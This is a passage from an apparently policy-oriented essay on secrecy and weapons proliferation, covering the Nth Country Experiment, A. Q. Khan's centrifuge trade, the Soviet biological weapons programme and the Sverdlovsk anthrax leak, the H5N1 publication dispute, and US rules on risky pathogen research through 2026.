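The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Collecting and sharing facts about hydrogen bombs became something of a civil-liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where it had ended up because it was mistakenly declassified.

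### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had already tested how much a bomb designer could learn without access to secrets. Its Nth Country Experiment took its name from the planners' term for whichever state might build a bomb next. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the experiment's rules, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published further declassified records.

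David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just earned doctorates in physics, started working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer who also had a physics doctorate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on nuclear weapons. They could read anything unclassified and ask for help with calculations, but they had to avoid classified material and put every technical question in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

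The experiment took nearly three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned, although Frank counts only three person-years of work. It ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, in which Livermore's specialists assessed what would have happened if the team's bomb had been detonated. Dobson and Selden had designed a plutonium bomb that was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that it would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

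The designers thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But a government that wanted a bomb could probably find three very good physicists.

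The team members received security clearances because, under the born-secret rule, anything they worked out about weapon design was Restricted Data, even though they worked from library books. In the records released so far, the Department of Energy has withheld even the list of public sources they consulted. The list might be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since a reader could learn from it where to look.

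The experiment left out most of what makes a bomb hard to build. Under its rules, the designers were to assume that any material could take any shape, so they did not have to obtain or machine materials. They made no plutonium and assembled nothing. By the project's estimate, producing the plutonium would be the main expense, at about $60 million for the plants and roughly $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people.

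The designers were also somewhat less isolated than a real foreign team would have been. They sent written questions to a committee that stood in for the imaginary country's experimental support groups, and senior Livermore staff provided the answers. Although the designers had no classified documents to read, experienced people carried out some of their calculations and told them how their proposed experiments would have turned out.

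### The skill that documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that documents alone cannot pass on the ability to make a bomb. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for a couple of generations, the skill might die out. Later builders would still have the textbooks and diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

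The wartime project gives some support to this. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them said that even the best computer programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so they had to judge which results to trust. One said that a new designer needed five years to become useful, and another said that full training took ten. A third had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up. Many of the designers had a reason to stress experience, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted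 to show that computers could not replace tests. But even the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that written knowledge was enough.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a third kind of evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates below. They count the Soviet programme from 1945, when Stalin gave it top priority.

| State | Start of programme | First test or weapon | Years |
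|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

Every later programme took longer than the original, although each could draw on more published information and the Soviet one had Fuchs's description of the American design. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. They still had to relearn how to handle several materials, and they ended up with a different design. Nearly all the countries that followed also had less money than the United States, and all of them had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that we therefore cannot tell from the dates how long the design work alone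 would have taken.

Livermore's staff could use American bomb material and read the Los Alamos documents, but their first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. These failures reveal little about how hard copying is, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Every other country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at its first attempt, which counts against the theory that building a bomb depends heavily on inherited skill.

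The Nth Country Experiment is also hard to reconcile with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that weapon design depends on judgement gained through experience. Three beginners produced a workable design on paper with no experienced designer to teach them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had mostly worked on compact modern weapons, where small errors matter, and they concede that judgement may matter less in a crude one. But the experiment did not include casting, machining and assembling dangerous materials, which much of their evidence concerns. The two findings are consistent if public information is enough to design a basic bomb, but building one still takes a good deal of trial and error.

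In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis similarly argues that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop it. States can also hire people who have this knowledge, as Iran appears to have done with a former Soviet weapons scientist.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuges

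Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole secrets about making bomb material. These were more useful to Pakistan than a bomb design would have been, because producing the material takes far more money and people than designing a bomb.

Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons in about 1972. The United States pressed other countries not to help Pakistan extract plutonium from reactor fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that this pressure may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enriching uranium instead. At the time Khan was working for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium that fissions easily from the rest. The same technology can produce material for bombs. Khan gained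 access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan in 1975. A Dutch government investigation that ran until 1980 concluded that Pakistan had obtained a Dutch design.

Even with the drawings, Pakistan still needed parts, special metals and people who could put the centrifuges together. It sent agents to its embassies to buy what it could not make. Khan began to order more components than the country needed, and when Pakistan moved to a newer type of centrifuge in the 1980s, he had old ones to spare. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, he turned the buying network into a selling network.

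Khan's dealings with Iran began in the mid-1980s. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that Iran received components for roughly 500 centrifuges. North Korea obtained enrichment technology and gave Pakistan missile technology in return. Libya bought the most complete package, which included drawings of a warhead and what the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* describes as almost a ready-made enrichment system.

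Export controls did little to stop this trade for nearly two decades. Many of the goods also had civilian uses. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes how traders hid their destination behind front companies and false certificates. In October 2003 Western governments seized thousands of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts that a German-owned ship was carrying to Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme, and Pakistan put Khan under house arrest. Pakistan's government maintained that he had acted alone, but it did not let foreign investigators question him. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that nobody knows everything he sold.

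The stolen designs helped Pakistan become a nuclear power. It is less clear that Khan's sales did the same for his customers. North Korea may already have had a few warheads when it bought from him. Libya had warhead drawings and much equipment but never built a bomb, and Dennis doubts that it had anyone who could have used them. According to American officials, Pakistan also received a bomb design from China, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master part of it.

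The parts on the ship were easier to recover than the information. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research group, warned that other states, or even terrorists, might have copies of the warhead drawings.

### Why only nine?

The difference between Kennedy's figure and today's shows that many countries that might have built a bomb have not, but it does not measure how well any policy worked, because Kennedy was giving a warning. Fitzpatrick, who edited an IISS study of nuclear black markets, names twelve countries that secretly sought nuclear weapons technology. Five of them (India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) went on to build weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. The other seven were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

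Secrecy about bomb design probably explains little of this. As in the Soviet case, hiding a design delays a bomb only if the fissile material would otherwise be ready before the design. The Nth Country team, working mostly part-time, produced a design in less than three years, while France's whole programme took five years and China's took nine.

For anyone who can steal or buy bomb material, the only remaining obstacles are the design and the skill to carry it out. Decades later, Selden thought that terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also concede that somebody prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. This risk is a good reason to keep designs secret even though states can work them out.

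Controlling nuclear material has done more than keeping bomb designs secret to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Information is easy to copy, but every kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium has to come from a plant. Inspectors can count the material, and intelligence agencies can look for the plants. (Computing power might play a similar part in AI.) American intelligence followed South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Iraq may have meant to use for plutonium, and Iraq turned to the harder task of enriching uranium. By 1991 it had bought much of the equipment it wanted but still had neither enough enriched uranium nor a finished bomb design, partly because it was short of skilled people.

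Khan's theft of centrifuge designs shows that controlling fissile material also depends on keeping some information secret. Centrifuge designs deserved more protection than bomb designs because they made it easier to enrich uranium, the most expensive part of building a bomb. Even so, the stolen designs did not let just anyone do it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. This record makes the treaty look more effective than it probably was, because governments that did not want a bomb had little to lose by signing. Iraq and Libya pursued weapons in secret while they were members. The treaty probably had more effect on undecided governments, since it gave them some assurance that their neighbours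 were not building bombs.

Secrecy and material controls are least able to explain why some rich countries didn't build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden had the engineers and nuclear industries to build bombs if they had been determined to, but chose not to. American protection made that choice easier for some of them. South Africa's decision to give up weapons it already had is even harder to attribute to a shortage of information or material. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, thought nuclear weapons would stop spreading only if countries could be persuaded that they were safer without them.

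These restraints affect one another, so no one can divide the credit precisely. A country is more likely to do without a bomb if material controls and inspections keep its neighbours from getting one, and controls are easier to enforce when only a few countries are trying to evade them. For countries with advanced industries, their own decisions not to build a bomb, supported by alliances and the treaty, probably mattered most. For poorer countries that wanted a bomb, the main obstacles were getting material and skilled people. Secrecy helped mainly by making material harder to produce, and in Pakistan's case it stopped helping when a contractor's employee took the designs to Pakistan.

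## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

Governments kept bomb designs secret so that other countries could not copy them. The Soviet Union had a further reason to hide its biological weapons after April 1972, when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce, test or transfer weapons made from bacteria, viruses or toxins. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest in the world.

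### A civilian cover

Soviet work on germ weapons began in about 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits much of its revival to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. For decades Soviet leaders had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Several scientists who worked in the programme thought he cared little about weapons and mainly wanted influence and money for research.

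In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that ran much of the new work. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, Biopreparat had about forty research and production facilities, and roughly half its staff worked on cures and antidotes. The whole programme, military and civilian, employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. It continued until 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop.

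Compartmentalisation hid the programme's purpose from many of its own staff, and people who do not know that a programme is illegal have little reason to expose it. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions. In briefings, the KGB told all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas is sure that the most senior intelligence officials knew the claim about the United States was false. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, told interviewers that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

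Pasechnik defected in 1989 while at a scientific conference. FAS reports that his account showed the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director. Before that, he had run one of its largest production plants, according to a University of Maryland (2013) history of the programme.

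Biopreparat had thus kept its secret for 16 years, unusually long for so large a workforce. If 25,000 people had each leaked at the illustrative rate of 0.001 a year used earlier with the lead-time formula, the secret would have lasted about two weeks. Compartmentalisation probably explains much of the difference, as it did in the Manhattan Project, and the KGB had people in every facility. Outsiders also couldn't rediscover the secret independently, as they could a fact of nature, because it was a cover-up. However, an accident in 1979 nearly exposed it.

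### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. The wind carried them south over houses and factories. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people who inhale the spores usually die within days of falling ill unless they quickly receive the right antibiotics. The first victims fell ill on 4 April, and new cases appeared until mid-May.

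*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The Russian government's list for compensating families had 68 names. The researchers left out three of them, because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Alibek put the deaths at about 105, but The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* notes that he had this figure only from others. The exact number is hard to settle because the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

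Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The story was believable because anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city that April. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented a detailed version in the United States. They described 96 patients and said that 79 had caught the disease by eating infected meat and 17 through the skin. Meselson and the colleagues who heard them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

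### How the researchers found the source

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had been asking since the early 1980s to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. His team got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. The team still had to work out where the spores had come from.

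The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with the families and friends of 43 of the dead to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. The team also copied names and dates from gravestones. It then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients, including some survivors, during the week of 2 April. Of these patients, 57 were placed in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

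Some patients who had seemed not to fit helped to date the release. Five men who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended classes for military reservists at an army base next to Compound 19. A diary showed that the classes had started on 2 April, so these men could not have inhaled the spores there before then. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did again that month. Animals had died in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

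Contaminated meat could not explain why the victims were along the path of one day's wind. The researchers concluded that the spores had blown from Compound 19, but they could not find out what its staff had been doing or why the spores escaped. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had already said in May 1992 that the KGB admitted the military was responsible.

### What the concealment cost

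The military did not tell the local health authorities what had happened. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, going by the dates Meselson and colleagues list. The people who died had most commonly fallen ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so a warning on the first day would have given doctors about a week to start many of them on antibiotics before they had any symptoms.

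The meat story also misdirected the response. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their households and took meat for testing, while officials at checkpoints burned uninspected meat from the south. But people do not normally catch anthrax from one another, so living with a patient was less of a risk than having been downwind on 2 April. Eighteen of the patients worked at a single ceramics factory in the strip. Anyone who knew about the release could have started with that factory and with the reservists, who had gone home each evening to other districts. A vaccination campaign did reach the right part of the city, and about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose, but it began only in mid-April. Nobody knows how many people an honest warning would have saved.

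The secrecy also kept medical information from doctors elsewhere. One victim at Sverdlovsk, the largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax, fell ill 43 days after exposure. Earlier estimates, based on very few cases, had put the delay at two to six days. A doctor relying on them might have stopped antibiotics much too early, and the correction took 15 years to reach the medical literature.

Soviet officials seem to have learned little about safety. In 1937 a scientist at the programme's main institute infected himself with plague and took it to Moscow, where he and two others died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island. Yet in 1949 the military began staffing the Sverdlovsk plant, which was in the middle of a populated area. In the early 1970s smallpox virus from an open-air weapons test infected a scientist on a passing research ship, and people died in the ship's home port. After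 the 1979 accident, Zilinskas reports, the authorities closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan. Outside experts could not insist on safer methods at a programme that did not officially exist, and the same difficulty arises when AI companies keep accidents secret.

Other governments had to guess what had happened. After rumours reached the West in late 1979, American analysts went back to old satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, according to the National Security Archive. The State Department's declassified 1980 *Intelligence Assessment* records that most of the agencies involved thought the Soviets very probably still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the plant was still producing them.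 Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* reports that the CIA asked Meselson to help assess the explanations. Leading American scientists publicly supported the Soviet account, according to a later NZ Herald article, and the argument went on for more than a decade.

The Soviets were suspicious of the Americans as well. In 1972 Soviet officials toured the former American weapons laboratories, which the United States was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks distrust of the American renunciation helped shape the Soviet decision to expand. The convention has no inspection system, so it gave neither side a way to check what the other was doing. This mutual suspicion resembles Bostrom's first-strike case.

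### Secrecy as a brake

Secrecy also made it harder for the programme to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that hiding a weapons programme restricts how knowledge spreads inside it. Germ weapons depend on tacit knowledge, as bomb design does, and living organisms add to the difficulty because they change and are sensitive to handling. The podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea) gives the example of Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists, and experienced weapons scientists came to train them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work.

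Compartmentalisation stops scientists from learning from one another, so a scientist may not know that somebody at another institute has already solved the same problem. Los Alamos largely avoided this by letting its scientists talk freely, which is also how Fuchs learned so much. Managers of secret programmes also have to choose people who will keep the secret, and these may not be the most capable; in South Africa's programme, for example, a dentist ran one of the facilities.

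Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later expanded the argument into a book, and replied to its critics in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). She pointed out that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting some 20 years earlier. In its last two decades, when it had the most money and staff, it failed to produce any weapons based on genetically engineered germs.

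The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked how such a badly organised programme had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that party and KGB officials interfered everywhere, and that the successes came from a few directors who worked around the system. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought the programme had too many faults for its failure with genetic engineering to show much about what a better-run one could do.

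It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet programme's trouble came from secrecy. The programme was already secret before 1972, and it also suffered from shortages, political interference and Lysenko's legacy. The American programme broke no treaty but still disappointed the US military, partly because it was poorly coordinated and had low priority.

The Soviet programme was dangerous despite its slow progress. According to a defector's account that Eden cites, it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Hymans noted that the Sverdlovsk accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the anthrax was still under development, and that germs are not a weapon until someone can deliver them reliably. But anthrax that an army can't yet deliver reliably can still kill people who live near the plant if it leaks.

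If the argument is right, the convention is more effective than its lack of inspections would suggest. By making these weapons illegal, it forces governments that want them to work in hiding and to accept the delays and mistakes that follow. How long this barrier lasts depends on whether people can learn the skills only from other people. The interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a machine that could look at a beginner's cell cultures and explain what was going wrong. She doubted that a machine could capture such knowledge. If AI systems come to do so, hidden programmes will lose one of their main handicaps.

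### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons. It had money and several years, but it failed with both anthrax and botulinum toxin. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the cult faced many of the same obstacles as the state programmes. It had to hide from the police, and it lost some of its practical skill when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security.

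The case is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it, because the cult's members also had almost no relevant training and might have failed even if they hadn't needed to hide. The cult's subway attack also shows that a group that can't make one kind of weapon may turn to another.

The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether Americans were calling biological weapons easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, took such statements more seriously, writing that his group had considered these weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to produce. These warnings were meant to prevent an attack, but they created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

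## Publishing research on dangerous viruses

Weapons programmes are secret from the start, but scientists in universities and public laboratories usually publish their methods so that others can check and use them. In late 2011 an American advisory board tried to keep part of this open research secret by asking two journals to remove details from papers about a bird flu virus. By then the experiments were over, and one of the scientists had already described his results at a conference.

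### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu. People rarely caught it, and it did not spread between them, but it killed many of those it infected. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed human cases and 340 deaths as of January 2012, a death rate of 59 per cent. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate too high because the count missed people with mild infections or no symptoms. Other researchers defended estimates of 30 to 80 per cent. Even a far lower rate would be disastrous in a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu.

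Two teams with US government funding investigated whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a virus that spread this way between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

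Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both. It had no legal power over the journals, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that they leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal.

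The board thought that full publication would do more harm than good. Its main concern was deliberate misuse, followed by accidents in laboratories repeating the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Waiting also kept the choice open, because someone who withholds a finding can still release it later, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review written for AI companies.

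Earlier publication would have let officials who tested wild and farmed birds look for the changes the two teams had found, and let other researchers use them in work on vaccines and treatments. The board had considered these benefits and judged them too small to justify the risk. Many flu researchers disagreed, and scientists on both sides argued in public.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). They defended their work as safe and important, but wanted time for governments and scientists to discuss it.

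### Who would get the full papers?

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the board's plan to print shortened papers and give the full versions to certain authorised researchers. But nobody had a system for doing this. Ken Berns, a board member, recalled in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

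Even a willing agency would have found the job hard. Many of the people who could best use the details worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, so the agency would have had to check applicants under many different governments and decide who had a real need. Each approved reader could also have leaked the details, so a list long enough to be useful might have been too long for the details to stay secret.

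Leaving some countries off the list was also risky, because countries that supplied viruses might have stopped if they could not read the results. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing flu samples in 2007 because it thought poorer countries got too little in return.

Redaction would also have protected less than it seemed to. Fouchier's announcement had already revealed that the experiment could succeed, and two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, so other good flu laboratories could probably have reproduced the result without the redacted details.

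In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva ended with a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. Days later the US government asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. Fouchier had since explained that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die of it, and the board concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared. In March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Berns said that the difficulty of redaction had also influenced the decision, so the board may still have been worried about misuse.

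Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. European Union rules control the export of equipment and knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and the Dutch government decided that sending the paper to an American journal counted as an export. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require one, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemption applied. The American board had no such legal power over publication.

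*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Shortened versions had been due in March, so the dispute delayed the papers by only a few months. The researchers extended their pause until January 2013, and American officials used the time to write rules for funding such experiments.

### Why secrecy does not prevent accidents

Removing details from a paper makes an experiment harder to copy, but it does nothing about a virus that already exists in a laboratory. In 2014 the two leading American public health agencies reported a series of mistakes. Staff had sent out live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. Others had found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier. A flu culture that seemed harmless contained H5N1. These mistakes happened at laboratories that should have had some of the best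 safety procedures in the country, and none involved a leak of secret information or a virus altered to spread more easily.

Publication can increase the risk of accidents by leading more laboratories to work with a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in ten years is then about 2 per cent with two laboratories and about 18 per cent with twenty. Secrecy would help if it kept the number at two. But it could also keep out safety experts, as it did in the Soviet programme behind the Sverdlovsk accident. If each laboratory became ten times as likely to have an escape as a result, the ten-year risk with two laboratories would also be about 18 per cent.

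The US government has increasingly tried to decide whether an experiment should happen, instead of who may read about it, because a virus that was never made can't be released by accident.

### Deciding before the experiment

When the H5N1 papers appeared, the United States had no general policy on research that made viruses more likely to cause a pandemic. In March 2012 it began reviewing proposals for federally funded research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if the work might, for example, make them more harmful or help them spread. In February 2013 the health department added seven conditions for experiments like Fouchier's.

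Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the new virus could also arise in nature. Studying a virus that would never appear naturally reveals little about the next pandemic, and such a virus could cause one only if somebody released it or let it escape. Another condition was that scientists expected to share the results widely. Before funding the work, the government would therefore consider whether it could accept publication, which avoids the problem the board faced in 2011.

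After the accidents of 2014, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged laboratories to stop creating germs that could cause a pandemic until someone had measured the risks and looked for safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. In October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals.

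The health department resumed funding in December 2017 under a new framework, which required an expert review above the level of the funding agency and called for results to be "responsibly communicated" instead of widely shared. Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety staff who answered a survey said their institutions did research that might create such germs. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

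The term "gain-of-function" added to the confusion. Biologists use it for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, while officials often used it only for research that needed special review. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, argued over whether the institute had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 was first found, but they meant different things by the term. Epstein writes that there is still no conclusive evidence of whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

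A framework that followed in May 2024 covered both moderately and highly dangerous germs and ended the automatic exemptions for vaccine work and disease monitoring. But it no longer required a newly created germ to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein worries that researchers could now justify creating new germs by pointing to an unknown future benefit.

The framework was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and calling for a stricter policy. That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or recreating an extinct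 one. A single independent body must review borderline proposals, and scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy counts information hazards as a harm to society but does little to control information. It suggests that journals consider extra review for risky papers, but it doesn't create a body to keep withheld details or decide who may read them. It also generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new germs, unless the work involves countries or institutions that the government distrusts. Someone could therefore use federal money to design a dangerous germ on a computer, but not to make it.

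Reactions were mixed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that officials had paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In late November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for researchers, still described the flagged work as paused until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued its own rules.

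The government has also tightened control of the materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies, some of which have long voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers that check both the order and the customer. NIH has given its researchers until July 2027 to comply when buying DNA and until October 2027 when buying machines that make it in the laboratory. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, in 王方's report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), welcomes the change but notes that it does not cover researchers without federal money. Like control of uranium, these checks can slow down people who already know what they want to make.

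### A public warning about mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why.

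Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants. The risk after an escape would be the same even if its maker had only wanted to produce a useful drug. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the argument rests on what biologists know about ordinary ones. The authors thought making one was probably at least ten years away.

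That distance made an open warning safer than it would have been for H5N1, because a reader could not make the organism. The warning also had to reach the people most likely to make it by mistake. Some of its authors had hoped to create mirror cells, and changed their minds after studying the danger. Secrecy would have left other laboratories working towards the same goal without knowing why they should stop.

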